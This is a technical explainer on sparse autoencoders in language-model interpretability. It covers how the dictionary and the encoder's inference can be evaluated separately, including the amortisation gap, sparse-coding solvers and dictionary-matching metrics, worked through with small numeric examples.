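# Judging a feature dictionary separately from the inference that uses it

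## What are a feature dictionary and a code, and how does a sparse autoencoder learn both?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those signals into parts that a person can recognise. It is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its inner workings. A trained SAE contains a dictionary, which is a fixed set of directions. If training went well, each direction stands for some property of the input, such as French text or computer code. The SAE also contains a procedure for working out, for each new input, which directions are present and how strongly, and most evaluations give the dictionary and this procedure a single combined score.

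### Activations, features and superposition

A language model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, and every layer updates that list. The list at one chosen layer is the activation, a vector x with d entries. Individual entries, or neurons, are often hard to interpret on their own. For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

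Directions that combine many neurons can be easier to interpret than single neurons. In some models that turn words into vectors, for example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. In the version that *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) made popular, a network represents each feature of its input as a direction. When several features are active, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The features can be complicated functions of the text, since only the step from feature strengths to activation is linear.

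It is unsettled how widely the linear representation hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weak form, on which some features are directions, from a strong form, on which all of them are. The strong form has counterexamples. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions, so no single direction could be the correct dictionary entry for it. Lee and colleagues also point out that much SAE work assumes the hypothesis without testing it. Any attempt to grade a dictionary by whether its directions are the right ones also assumes it.

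A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model seems to need far more features than that. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, because an active feature looks like faint activity in every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Elhage and colleagues showed this tradeoff in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions, since features that seldom occur together seldom interfere.

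The smallest case of superposition has two features in one dimension. They point in opposite directions, so the activation is the first feature's strength minus the second's, and we read positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second. This fails only when both are active at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that as the features become rarer, a readout that cuts off negative values in this way recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A network can therefore store features linearly in superposition even when recovering them accurately requires a nonlinear readout.

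### One activation, many codes

A dictionary is a matrix D whose columns, the atoms, are the candidate feature directions. The model of an activation is

x ≈ Dz + b

where b is a constant offset and z, the code, lists one coefficient for each atom. If superposition is real, D should have more atoms than the activation has dimensions, which makes it overcomplete. There are then more unknown coefficients than equations to pin them down, and one activation has infinitely many codes.

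Suppose a two-dimensional dictionary has no offset and three atoms of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal between them, (0.71, 0.71). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms, which gives the code (1, 1, 0). It is also 1.41 times the diagonal, which gives the code (0, 0, 1.41). Averaging these two codes gives a third, (0.5, 0.5, 0.71). All three codes rebuild the activation exactly, but each represents the input as containing a different set of features.

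Researchers break the tie by assuming that any one input involves only a few of the many possible features. They therefore prefer the code with the fewest non-zero coefficients, which here is the diagonal alone. The average number of active atoms per input is called L0, and a low L0 means a sparse code. Finding the sparsest accurate code exactly is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out for large dictionaries, so the classical approach instead penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, called the L1 norm. For the three codes above, the sums are 2, 1.41 and 1.71, so the L1 penalty also favours the diagonal alone.

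Put together, the sparse coding objective is to choose D, b and a code zᵢ for every activation xᵢ so as to minimise

Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Dzᵢ − b‖² + λ‖zᵢ‖₁ ), with every atom of length one.

The number λ sets the weight of the activity penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The restriction on atom length is needed because doubling every atom and halving every coefficient would otherwise halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The L1 penalty also pulls even the correct coefficients towards zero, a side effect called shrinkage. With λ at 0.2, the best coefficient on the diagonal atom in the example falls from 1.41 to 1.31.

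### The classical alternation

The objective is hard to minimise over the codes and the dictionary D together but manageable over either alone. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which alternates between two steps. The first holds D fixed and solves for the codes, one activation at a time. The second holds the codes fixed and adjusts D to reduce the squared error. The steps repeat until neither improves the objective much.

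The method comes from the study of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field treated small patches of landscape photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns, which serve as the atoms. For each patch, they first found the coefficients by running an optimiser until the loss changed by less than one per cent. After every 100 patches, they adjusted the patterns by a small step to lower the average loss. After about 4,000 steps, the 192 patterns had become localised and oriented, much like the stimuli that excite simple cells in the visual cortex.

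They also ran the same inference, with the same penalty, on the random patterns they started from. The entropy of the coefficients, which they wanted to be low, was 4.6 bits with the random patterns and 4.0 bits with the learned ones. The inference was the same both times, so the improvement came from the dictionary.

*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) studies dictionaries with more atoms than the input has effective dimensions. When atoms overlap, a sparse code uses only those needed to represent the input. Whether it includes a given atom depends on which other atoms can represent the same input, so the map from input to code is no longer linear, although the map from code back to input still is.

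### How an SAE learns both parts at once

Solving a separate optimisation problem for every input takes a lot of computation at the scale of language models. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms for a layer of 512 neurons. They tried several classical methods and settled on the SAE, partly for its speed. They were also concerned that a powerful solver might find features that the model itself cannot extract from its activations. An SAE's encoder resembles the model's own layers and should be about as capable.

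The encoder replaces the solver with a trained function, an arrangement called amortised inference:

encoder: z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

decoder: x̂ = Dz + b

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each row of W, with its bias in c, determines when one atom is active, and the row and the atom together make up a latent. The loss has the same two terms as the sparse coding objective, but z is now restricted to codes the encoder can compute in one pass.

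Gradient descent on this loss trains W, c, D and b together. The gradient for the dictionary is −2(x − x̂)zᵀ, so a training step moves each atom towards the remaining error in proportion to the coefficient the encoder gave it. An atom whose coefficient is zero gets no update on that input, and an atom that the encoder activates on the wrong inputs drifts towards whatever those inputs have in common. In the classical alternation, each dictionary update uses codes that a solver has just fitted to the current atoms. An SAE instead uses the encoder's current estimates, while the encoder learns to suit the current atoms, so errors in the encoder can cause errors in the dictionary and vice versa.

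Setting W equal to the transpose of D, which has the same shape, makes each latent's encoder row point along its own atom, but this can produce poor reconstructions. In the three-atom example with biases at zero, the activation (1, 1) gives coefficients of 1, 1 and 1.41. All three atoms fire, and the reconstruction is (2, 2), twice what it should be. A better row for the first atom is (1, −1), which gives 1 when the activation is (1, 0) and 0 when it is (1, 1), even though it points 45 degrees away from the atom.

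In a trained SAE, a latent's encoder row can point in a different direction from its atom. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits). Their atoms were close together, but their encoder rows were further apart, which helped keep each latent from activating on the others' text. In a replication published alongside that paper, Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between encoder and decoder weights, where 1 would mean the same direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give the general rule for linear readouts in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. The vector that reads a feature must be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, but those directions need not be perpendicular to each other.

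However the rows are tilted, no weighted sum in the example can pick out the diagonal atom, because any sum that is zero or less on both (1, 0) and (0, 1) is also zero or less on (1, 1). Adding a bias can fix this at one signal strength but not at every strength. More generally, Garg and colleagues show that to recover m features of which at most k are active, an unrestricted algorithm needs on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions, while linear readouts need nearly k² times a logarithmic factor. Adding a bias and an activation function to each readout does not help much. An SAE can therefore lose accuracy by using its encoder's code instead of the best code for the same dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues call this loss the amortisation gap.

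### The main variants

Most newer SAEs keep the linear decoder of the ReLU SAE above but change the encoder, the objective or both. A TopK SAE changes both. Its encoder keeps the k largest coefficients and zeroes the others, so the objective no longer needs an L1 penalty, and this avoids shrinkage. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled TopK SAEs up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. BatchTopK changes only the TopK encoder, keeping the largest coefficients across a whole batch of inputs, so that k becomes an average and a complicated input can use more atoms than a simple one. JumpReLU changes the encoder by giving each latent its own learned threshold and passing values above it unchanged. It also changes the objective, which usually penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values. A Matryoshka SAE changes the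 objective by adding up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries, each containing the smaller ones, and can keep the same form of encoder.

Changing only the encoder also changes the dictionary, because training adjusts the atoms to reconstruct activations from the encoder's codes. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructs activations better than ReLU at the same sparsity. The improvement could come from better atoms, better coefficients on similar atoms, or both, and the comparison was not designed to distinguish these explanations.

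### Two routes to the same score

SAEs are usually evaluated by L0 and explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation. Both metrics are measured on the output of the whole SAE.

Suppose the true feature is the diagonal and the activation is again (1, 1). One SAE has the right atom, but its encoder returns a coefficient of 1 instead of 1.41. Another has an atom that points 17 degrees off, with the best coefficient for that atom. Both use one active atom and leave a squared error of 0.17. Using a solver to find the best coefficient would remove the first SAE's error but leave the second's unchanged. Real SAEs can have both faults, spread over thousands of latents, and the overall score does not show how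 much of the error comes from each.

In Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Lewis Smith wrote in 2024 that SAEs encourage people to see learning a dictionary and computing codes as "two entangled subproblems, but they can be usefully separated". The post tried this by discarding trained encoders and computing codes with a solver. Whether the dictionary or the code matters more depends on the job. Steering, where a researcher adds an atom to a model's activations to change its behaviour, needs only a good direction. A monitor that raises an alarm when a feature appears depends on the coefficients, so even a perfect atom is little use if the encoder fires on the wrong inputs.

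## How far does an encoder fall short of the best code for its own dictionary?

For a fixed dictionary, the sparse coding objective gives a cost to every code z that one might propose for an activation x:

E(z) = ‖x − Dz − b‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The amortisation gap on that input is the cost of the encoder's code, f(x), minus the lowest cost that any code can reach with the same D and b:

gap(x) = E(f(x)) − min E(z)

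In the three-atom example with λ at 0.2, the best code for the activation (1, 1) puts 1.31 on the diagonal atom and has a loss of 0.27. An encoder that puts 1 on the same atom has a loss of 0.37, so its gap is 0.10. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, so for them it is natural to compare the squared errors of two codes with the same number of active atoms.

Some of the gap comes from the form of the encoder, since even the best weights for a ReLU encoder may leave a gap. The rest comes from training that stops short of the best weights. If f* is the best encoder of a given form, then, averaging over inputs,

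gap = [E(f(x)) − E(f*(x))] + [E(f*(x)) − min E(z)]

Better training can shrink only the left bracket, and shrinking the right one requires a more flexible encoder. Since f* is unknown in practice, a large gap in a trained SAE does not by itself show which bracket it comes from.

The gap also depends on the inputs. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out that an encoder adapts to the combinations of features in its training data, so its codes can get worse when familiar features occur in new combinations. A solver computes the code for each input from scratch, so it doesn't depend on which combinations appeared in training.

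### A perfect dictionary with a wrong code

A small example uses five atoms in a four-dimensional space. Four of them, e1 to e4, point along the axes, and the fifth is d5 = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2. The activation is x = e1 + 0.8 e2, or (1, 0.8, 0, 0). The dictionary contains all the true directions, so any error must come from the inference.

A simple encoder takes the inner product of x with every atom and keeps the two largest. The inner products are 1, 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.9, so it keeps e1 and d5 and misses e2. The atom d5 is not part of x, but it overlaps with both atoms that are. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that an atom's inner product with the activation is its true coefficient plus interference, which is the sum of the other coefficients, each multiplied by the overlap between its atom and this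 one. For d5 the true coefficient is 0 and the interference is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

With the inner products as coefficients, the reconstruction has a squared error of 0.73, compared with a squared length of 1.64 for x. The best coefficients for e1 and d5 lower the error to 0.43. The support is wrong, so reducing the error further would require changing it.

This encoder reuses the atoms as its weights, as some real SAEs do. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that also learns a scale, a bias and thresholds for each latent. An encoder with its own weights may do better. For example, suppose the row for e1 is (1, −⅓, −⅓, −⅓), e2, e3 and e4 have matching rows, and the row for d5 has an added bias of −0.5. The five values for x are then 0.73, 0.47, −0.6, −0.6 and 0.4, and keeping the top two gives the right support. This encoder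 also responds correctly to d5 alone, as long as d5's strength is above 0.5. However, its coefficients for x are still too small, at 0.73 and 0.47 instead of 1 and 0.8.

### How solvers find a better code

Matching pursuit builds a code one atom at a time. It keeps track of the residual, the part of the activation that the code does not yet reconstruct. At each step it finds the atom with the largest inner product with the residual, takes that inner product as the atom's coefficient, and subtracts the atom's contribution from the residual. In the example, it selects e1 first, which leaves a residual of (0, 0.8, 0, 0). The inner product with d5 has fallen from 0.9 to 0.4, so the next step selects e2, which reduces the residual to zero.

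Matching pursuit is a method for minimising the squared error using at most k atoms. It isn't guaranteed to find the best answer, partly because it never revises a coefficient. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that when two active atoms overlap, it sets the coefficient of the one it selects first too high. For the activation e1 + 0.8 d5, matching pursuit gives e1 a coefficient of 1.4, which includes 0.4 that comes from d5, and then gives d5 only 0.6.

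Orthogonal matching pursuit fixes this by refitting all the selected coefficients by least squares after every selection. Here it returns the correct coefficients, 1 and 0.8. It still cannot drop an atom it should not have selected.

Exact least-squares solvers run poorly on the chips that run language models, so Google DeepMind used an approximation called gradient pursuit. After selecting an atom, it computes the inner products g of the residual r with all the atoms selected so far, and changes their coefficients in the direction g. A step of size 1 changes the reconstruction by c = Dg, and the step size that reduces the error most is (c·r)/(c·c). Google DeepMind's version then sets any negative coefficients to zero, to match the non-negative codes of an SAE. For e1 + 0.8 d5, two steps of gradient pursuit give the same 1.4 and 0.6 as matching pursuit, because the residual is perpendicular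 to e1 when the second step begins. A third step would start to lower the 1.4, but it would also add a third atom.

ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, minimises the L1 objective E(z) and updates all the coefficients at once. Each iteration takes a step that reduces the squared error and then shrinks every coefficient towards zero:

z ← S(z + ηDᵀ(x − b − Dz))

The operation S subtracts ηλ/2 from each positive coefficient and sets any negative result to zero. If the code may contain negative coefficients, S shrinks those towards zero in the same way. The step size η must not exceed one over the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which makes it 0.5 in the five-atom example. With λ at 0.2 and all coefficients starting at zero, the first iteration gives 0.45 for e1, 0.35 for e2 and 0.40 for d5. By the fourth iteration the values are 0.68, 0.49 and 0.30, and they converge to 0.9, 0.7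 and 0. Unlike matching pursuit, ISTA can remove an atom that it used in early iterations.

FISTA is a faster version of ISTA that uses momentum. Before each update, it moves the code a little further in the direction of its last change. After t iterations, the objective is guaranteed to be within a constant times 1/t² of its minimum.

The first iteration of ISTA from zero is a one-pass encoder, made up of a linear map, a bias and a ReLU. Learned ISTA (LISTA) treats a fixed number of iterations as the layers of a network and trains each layer's matrices and thresholds, whereas ISTA derives them from D. Barin-Pacela and colleagues put the number of layers at 10 to 20, compared with 100 to 300 iterations of FISTA for a similar solution. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that supervised training of LISTA requires many activations paired with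 their codes, and it presents the SAE encoder as a one-layer relative of LISTA. LISTA is also a form of amortised inference, so it can fail on unfamiliar inputs. According to *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026), LISTA's parameters must satisfy certain conditions for it to work on all sparse signals.

The table compares computation by the number of multiplications in the main matrix operations. The dictionary has 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions, and the pursuit methods use 32 active atoms.

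| Method | What it minimises | Multiplications per input | Can it revise its choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE encoder | Average loss over the training data | 13 million | No |
| Matching pursuit | Squared error with at most k atoms | 0.4 billion | No |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | The same | 0.4 billion, plus 32 small least-squares fits | Coefficients only |
| Gradient pursuit | The same | 1.2 billion | Coefficients, and it can drop an atom by setting it to zero |
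| FISTA, 100 iterations | Squared error plus L1 penalty | 2.6 billion | Yes |
| LISTA, 10 layers | Average loss over the training data | 3.0 billion | Yes |

LISTA loses its advantage at this size because each layer has a matrix with one entry for every pair of atoms, or 285 million entries. FISTA can avoid such a matrix by applying D and its transpose in turn.

### Comparing a code with the truth

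Researchers can estimate an SAE's amortisation gap by running a good solver on its dictionary. Checking whether a code matches the true feature activations is harder and requires synthetic data, for which they know which features are active and how strongly.

Code MCC measures how well the coefficients of the latents correlate with those of the true features across many inputs. An algorithm matches latents to features one to one to maximise the total correlation, and the score is the average correlation over the matched pairs. Correlation ignores scale, so code MCC does not penalise an encoder that makes all of a latent's coefficients too small by the same factor. Code MCC also falls when the dictionary's atoms are wrong, so the encoders being compared must share one dictionary if the score is to measure inference alone.

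Support precision is the share of active latents whose matched features are present, and support recall is the share of the features present that the code includes. In the five-atom example, the one-shot encoder scores 0.5 on both. These measures can reveal a failure that code MCC does not. In one set of experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90 per cent of their latents on each input, with a precision of about 0.1. Such an encoder hardly selects features at all, but differences in the size of its coefficients can still produce some correlation with the true features.

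Firing F1 applies the same idea to one latent across many inputs. Suppose a feature is present in 100 inputs and its latent fires on 200, including 80 of those 100. Precision is 0.4, recall is 0.8, and their harmonic mean, the F1, is 0.53. Because each latent gets its own score, researchers can report rare features separately. Vafaii and colleagues do this for the rarest quarter of the features in SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark.

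A lower-cost code is not always closer to the truth. For x = e1 + 0.8 e2 and λ = 0.2, the true code costs 0.36, while ISTA converges to a code that costs 0.34 because of shrinkage. That code still has the correct support. But if an input actually contains all four of e1 to e4, each with a strength of 0.5, their sum is exactly d5. The lowest-cost code then uses d5 alone and costs 0.19, while the true code costs 0.40. An encoder that returned the true code would therefore have a gap of 0.21, while a perfect solver would have no gap despite getting every feature wrong.

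This has a statistical explanation. Minimising the objective gives the most probable code if the noise is Gaussian and the coefficients are independent and usually close to zero. If features do not behave that way, the code that minimises it may be a poor guess. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, give an example from image models, where neighbouring patches tend to contain the same things but the usual objective treats each patch separately. They added a term that favours agreement between neighbours. On synthetic data, this improved the recovery of the true concepts in 288 of 300 settings. On a real image model, the features matched concepts better, but the reconstructions got worse.

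### When a sparse code is unique

The input with four features is ambiguous because two codes give the same activation. A condition from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, rules this out. A dictionary has the restricted isometry property of order s if, for some δ below 1,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most s non-zero coefficients. In other words, D roughly preserves the length of sparse codes. Two codes with k active atoms each can differ in at most 2k places. If the property holds at order 2k, their difference cannot map to zero, and so they must give different activations. When δ is small enough and there is no noise, L1 minimisation also finds the right code.

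In the five-atom dictionary, the atoms cancel only in a combination that uses all five, as in e1 + e2 + e3 + e4 − 2 d5 = 0. Two different codes with two active atoms each therefore can't produce the same vector, but a code with four active atoms can produce the same vector as a code with one.

Random dictionaries have this property with high probability when the number of dimensions is at least on the order of k log(n/k), where n is the number of atoms. It is much less clear whether learned dictionaries have it. If two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.99, δ is at least 0.99, and SAEs often learn groups of similar atoms, such as the base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues found. Checking the property directly is impractical for a large dictionary.

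### What a one-layer encoder cannot do

O'Neill and colleagues use this property to describe a case that solvers can handle and SAE encoders cannot. At most K of N features are active, with K ≥ 2. The activation has M dimensions, with K log(N/K) ≤ M < N, and the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property. Under these conditions, compressed sensing can recover the codes up to their signs. They prove that an encoder made of one linear map followed by a ReLU cannot recover all of them.

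The proof considers N inputs, each with a different single feature active, and lists the encoder's pre-activations (the values before the ReLU) in an N × N table. For the output to be right, each diagonal entry must equal the strength of the active feature, and every other entry must be zero or negative. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the pre-activations are the sum of the first two rows, because the encoder is linear before the ReLU. The total for feature 1 must still equal the strength of feature 1, so feature 2 must contribute exactly zero to it. The same holds for every pair, so all the off-diagonal entries are zero. The diagonal entries are non-zero, so the table has rank N. But the pre-activations are a linear function of an M-dimensional activation, so the rank is at most M. Since M is less than N, this is a contradiction.

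Vafaii and colleagues extend the result to a wider class of encoders. Suppose each feature is either on or off and the noise is Gaussian. If an atom partly overlaps with another, no function of a single weighted sum of the activation gives the exact probability that its feature is on, because evidence for one feature can weaken the case for another. For example, wet grass suggests either rain or a sprinkler, but if the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less so. How much the roof matters depends on how wet the grass is, and a fixed weighted sum cannot capture this. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and BatchTopK SAEs once they use a fixed threshold, but not TopK SAEs, where whether a latent fires depends on the values of all the others.

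Both results concern whether an encoder can be perfect. O'Neill and colleagues show that an encoder must fail on some K-sparse signals, but not how many or how badly. They note that their theorem seems to contradict earlier ones, which prove that a ReLU encoder close to the true dictionary finds the right support with high probability when the codes come from a suitable random distribution. These theorems can all hold if the encoder fails only on combinations of features that almost never occur. The size of the gap on real activations therefore has to be measured, and experiments suggest that it is not negligible. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), orthogonal matching pursuit on the most compressed dictionaries raised the share of the language model's loss recovered by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B. Google DeepMind found that an encoder and gradient pursuit agreed closely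 on a feature's strong activations but hardly at all on its weak ones.

### Three tests with known features

O'Neill and colleagues also ran experiments on synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and exactly 3 active features per input. They compared an SAE encoder with solvers and with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has at least one hidden layer between input and code.

In one setting, the encoders trained with the true codes as targets. This involved no dictionary, so it is the cleanest comparison of the two forms of encoder. The widest MLP, with 1,024 hidden units, reached a code MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. The difference was slightly larger in a bigger version with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features. The MLPs passed the SAE encoder's best score at about the same total computation regardless of width, which suggests that the SAE encoder was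 limited by its form rather than by a lack of training.

In another setting they fixed the dictionary to the true one and trained only the encoders. The MLP's code MCC was nearly 10 per cent higher than the SAE encoder's, and a solver that started from the SAE's codes did best, with an MCC of around 0.75. This setting comes closest to measuring the amortisation gap as defined above, but according to the paper, the encoders minimise only the reconstruction error, while the solver's objective also includes an L1 penalty. With 16 unknown coefficients and 8 dimensions, many codes reconstruct an input perfectly, so some of the solver's advantage may come from its objective rather than from better optimisation.

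In the last setting, the realistic one, each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes. Sparse coding, which alternates between the two, had a code MCC more than 10 per cent above the others. Sparse coding and the MLP both had a dictionary MCC about 10 per cent above the SAE's. Running a solver on the SAE's learned dictionary gave a code MCC similar to that of the SAE's own encoder. The solver had been the best method when the dictionary was correct, so its advantage seems to depend on having good atoms.

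Differences in score between methods are more informative than how far each score falls below 1. O'Neill and colleagues describe the true coefficients as draws from a standard normal distribution, so half of them are negative, and a ReLU cannot output a negative number. An encoder that got every positive coefficient exactly right and returned zero for the rest would therefore have a code MCC of only about 0.73.

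The tests also used basic versions of the methods and did not include TopK or JumpReLU SAEs. A classical dictionary-learning program with a better solver clearly outperformed all the tested methods on the same kind of data. The main experiments made every feature equally common and independent of the others. When O'Neill and colleagues made some features much more common than others, code MCC in the realistic setting dropped from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, and sparse coding still led, but by a smaller margin.

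### The GPT-2 comparison

To test whether stronger inference gives features that people can still interpret, O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods, each with 16,896 atoms, on 406 million tokens of activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small: an ordinary SAE, a method with an MLP encoder of 8,448 hidden units, and a sparse coding method that took 100 solver steps per batch. By their formulas, one solver step at this size takes about as much computation as a full pass through the SAE.

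They then picked 500 features at random from each method. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each feature based on the ten tokens that activated it most and its effect on the model's predictions. A second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to judge which of several new examples activated the feature. The median F1 of these judgements was 0.83 for the MLP encoder and about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding. This F1 measures how well a short explanation predicts a feature's activity. It differs from firing F1, which can't be computed here because nobody knows the true features of GPT-2.

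Each method had also learned its own dictionary, so the MLP's higher score could come from better atoms, better codes or both. The sparse coding result is particularly hard to interpret because its codes were sparser than the SAE's, with about 19 active atoms per token compared with 36, and its reconstruction error was higher. O'Neill and colleagues think poor training explains sparse coding's low score. They conclude from the MLP's result that an encoder need not be simple for its features to be interpretable. The experiment supports that conclusion, but it does not settle Bricken and colleagues' concern about powerful inference, because a feature can be easy to describe without playing any part in the model's computation.

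### Encoders that aim to narrow the gap

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 put some of the solver's computation back into the SAE. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced the MP-SAE, whose encoder runs a fixed number of matching pursuit steps and is trained by passing gradients through all of them. Each step works only on what the earlier steps left unexplained, so the MP-SAE avoids the one-shot encoder's mistake in the five-atom example. It also tends to select broad features first and finer ones later. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the MP-SAE's reconstruction is guaranteed to improve with every atom selected, so users can choose the sparsity after training.

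Better reconstruction has not reliably made the features more useful. Vafaii and colleagues review tests that David Chanin, one of their co-authors, ran on MP-SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. The MP-SAEs reconstructed activations better than SAEs with ordinary encoders but did worse on sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents can identify a concept. They also took much longer to train. Chanin advised against them as a first choice for practical work.

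Other designs are compromises between an encoder and a solver. In *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) argue that using a single encoder for all inputs conflicts with finding the best code for each one, and they replace it with several encoders that work in groups. Their method left no dead latents (ones that never fire) on Gemma, but Vafaii and colleagues report that it scored below a standard SAE on the same kind of probing test. In *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026), a network modelled on LISTA makes a first estimate of the code and a solver then refines it. With enough refinement, errors in the first estimate require extra computation but need not affect the final code.

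Vafaii and colleagues' method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It estimates the probability that each feature is on and updates all the estimates repeatedly, with active features suppressing others whose atoms overlap with theirs. On Gemma-2-2B, with 524,000 latents and 10 updates per input, it identified concepts from a single latent with an accuracy of 0.789, compared with 0.774 for the best SAE trained on the same amount of data. It also scored higher, 0.827 against 0.748, on a test of changing one attribute of a subject while leaving the rest unchanged.

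BeFOND also gives rare features larger updates when learning the dictionary, so these differences do not measure the amortisation gap. A more specific test removed only the suppression between overlapping features. On synthetic data, the learned atoms then matched the true ones less well, and the drop was larger when the features overlapped more. Better inference during training had therefore produced a better dictionary.

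## How can a dictionary be scored without its encoder?

A dictionary is a fixed list of directions, called atoms, so researchers can examine it without knowing which atoms an encoder would activate. With synthetic data, they can compare the atoms with the directions that generated the data. With a real model, where nobody knows the true directions, they can check whether a second training run produces the same atoms, or measure how much the atoms overlap. They can also run the same solver on several dictionaries and compare the reconstructions. These methods can rank the same dictionaries differently, because each relies on a different assumption about what makes a dictionary good.

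### Matching atoms to true directions

When researchers know the true directions, the usual score is dictionary MCC. It starts from the cosine similarity between each atom wⱼ and each true direction dᵢ, ignoring the sign. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for optimal pairing, then matches atoms to true directions one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. With L atoms and N true directions, all of length one,

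dictionary MCC = Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ| / min(L, N), summed over the matched pairs.

A simpler score is mean maximum cosine similarity, which takes the best match for each vector and lets several vectors share one. Suppose the true directions are the three axes of a three-dimensional space, and the atoms are (1, 0, 0), (0.96, 0.28, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The first two atoms are near-duplicates, and no atom is close to the second axis. The atoms' best matches have similarities of 1, 0.96 and 0.8, so the mean maximum is 0.92 even though the second axis is poorly matched. Dictionary MCC is only 0.69, because one-to-one matching pairs the second atom with the second axis, at 0.28. Averaging over the best matches of the true directions gives 0.80, because the second axis's best match is only 0.6.

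Researchers also count the atoms whose similarity exceeds a threshold, often 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. In the example, all three atoms pass on their best match, but only two pass after one-to-one matching. The count is easy to understand, but an atom at 0.71 counts the same as a perfect match.

The score that random atoms would get depends on the data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses 16,384 true directions in 768 dimensions, where a random direction scores about 0.15 against its best match. In the small tests by O'Neill and colleagues, with 16 directions in 8 dimensions, it scores nearly 0.7. A score of 0.8 would therefore mean much more in the larger setting. Dictionary MCC also doesn't count true directions that have no partner, so a dictionary of 4,096 atoms could score 1 on data with 16,384 features while missing three quarters of them.

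All these scores assume that each feature has a single direction, and they are useful only if results on synthetic data carry over to real models. Google DeepMind found some reason to doubt that they carry over. When the team varied the width and sparsity of SAEs trained on a toy model of superposition, the results changed sharply at the true number of features, but the team never saw such a clear change in language models. The toy SAEs also tended to recover the true directions perfectly without the techniques that real SAEs need to revive dead latents.

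### Agreement between training runs

When the true directions are unknown, researchers can retrain an SAE from different random starting weights and check whether it learns the same atoms. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed.

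They matched the latents twice with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder rows and once by atoms. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared, and 30 per cent for an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

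This criterion scores whole latents, so a latent can fail because of its encoder row alone. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports two scores that use only the atoms: the mean maximum cosine similarity between two dictionaries, and the share of atoms with a best match above 0.7. Whether whole latents or only atoms were scored made little difference in Paulo and Belrose's data, because encoder and atom similarities rose and fell together.

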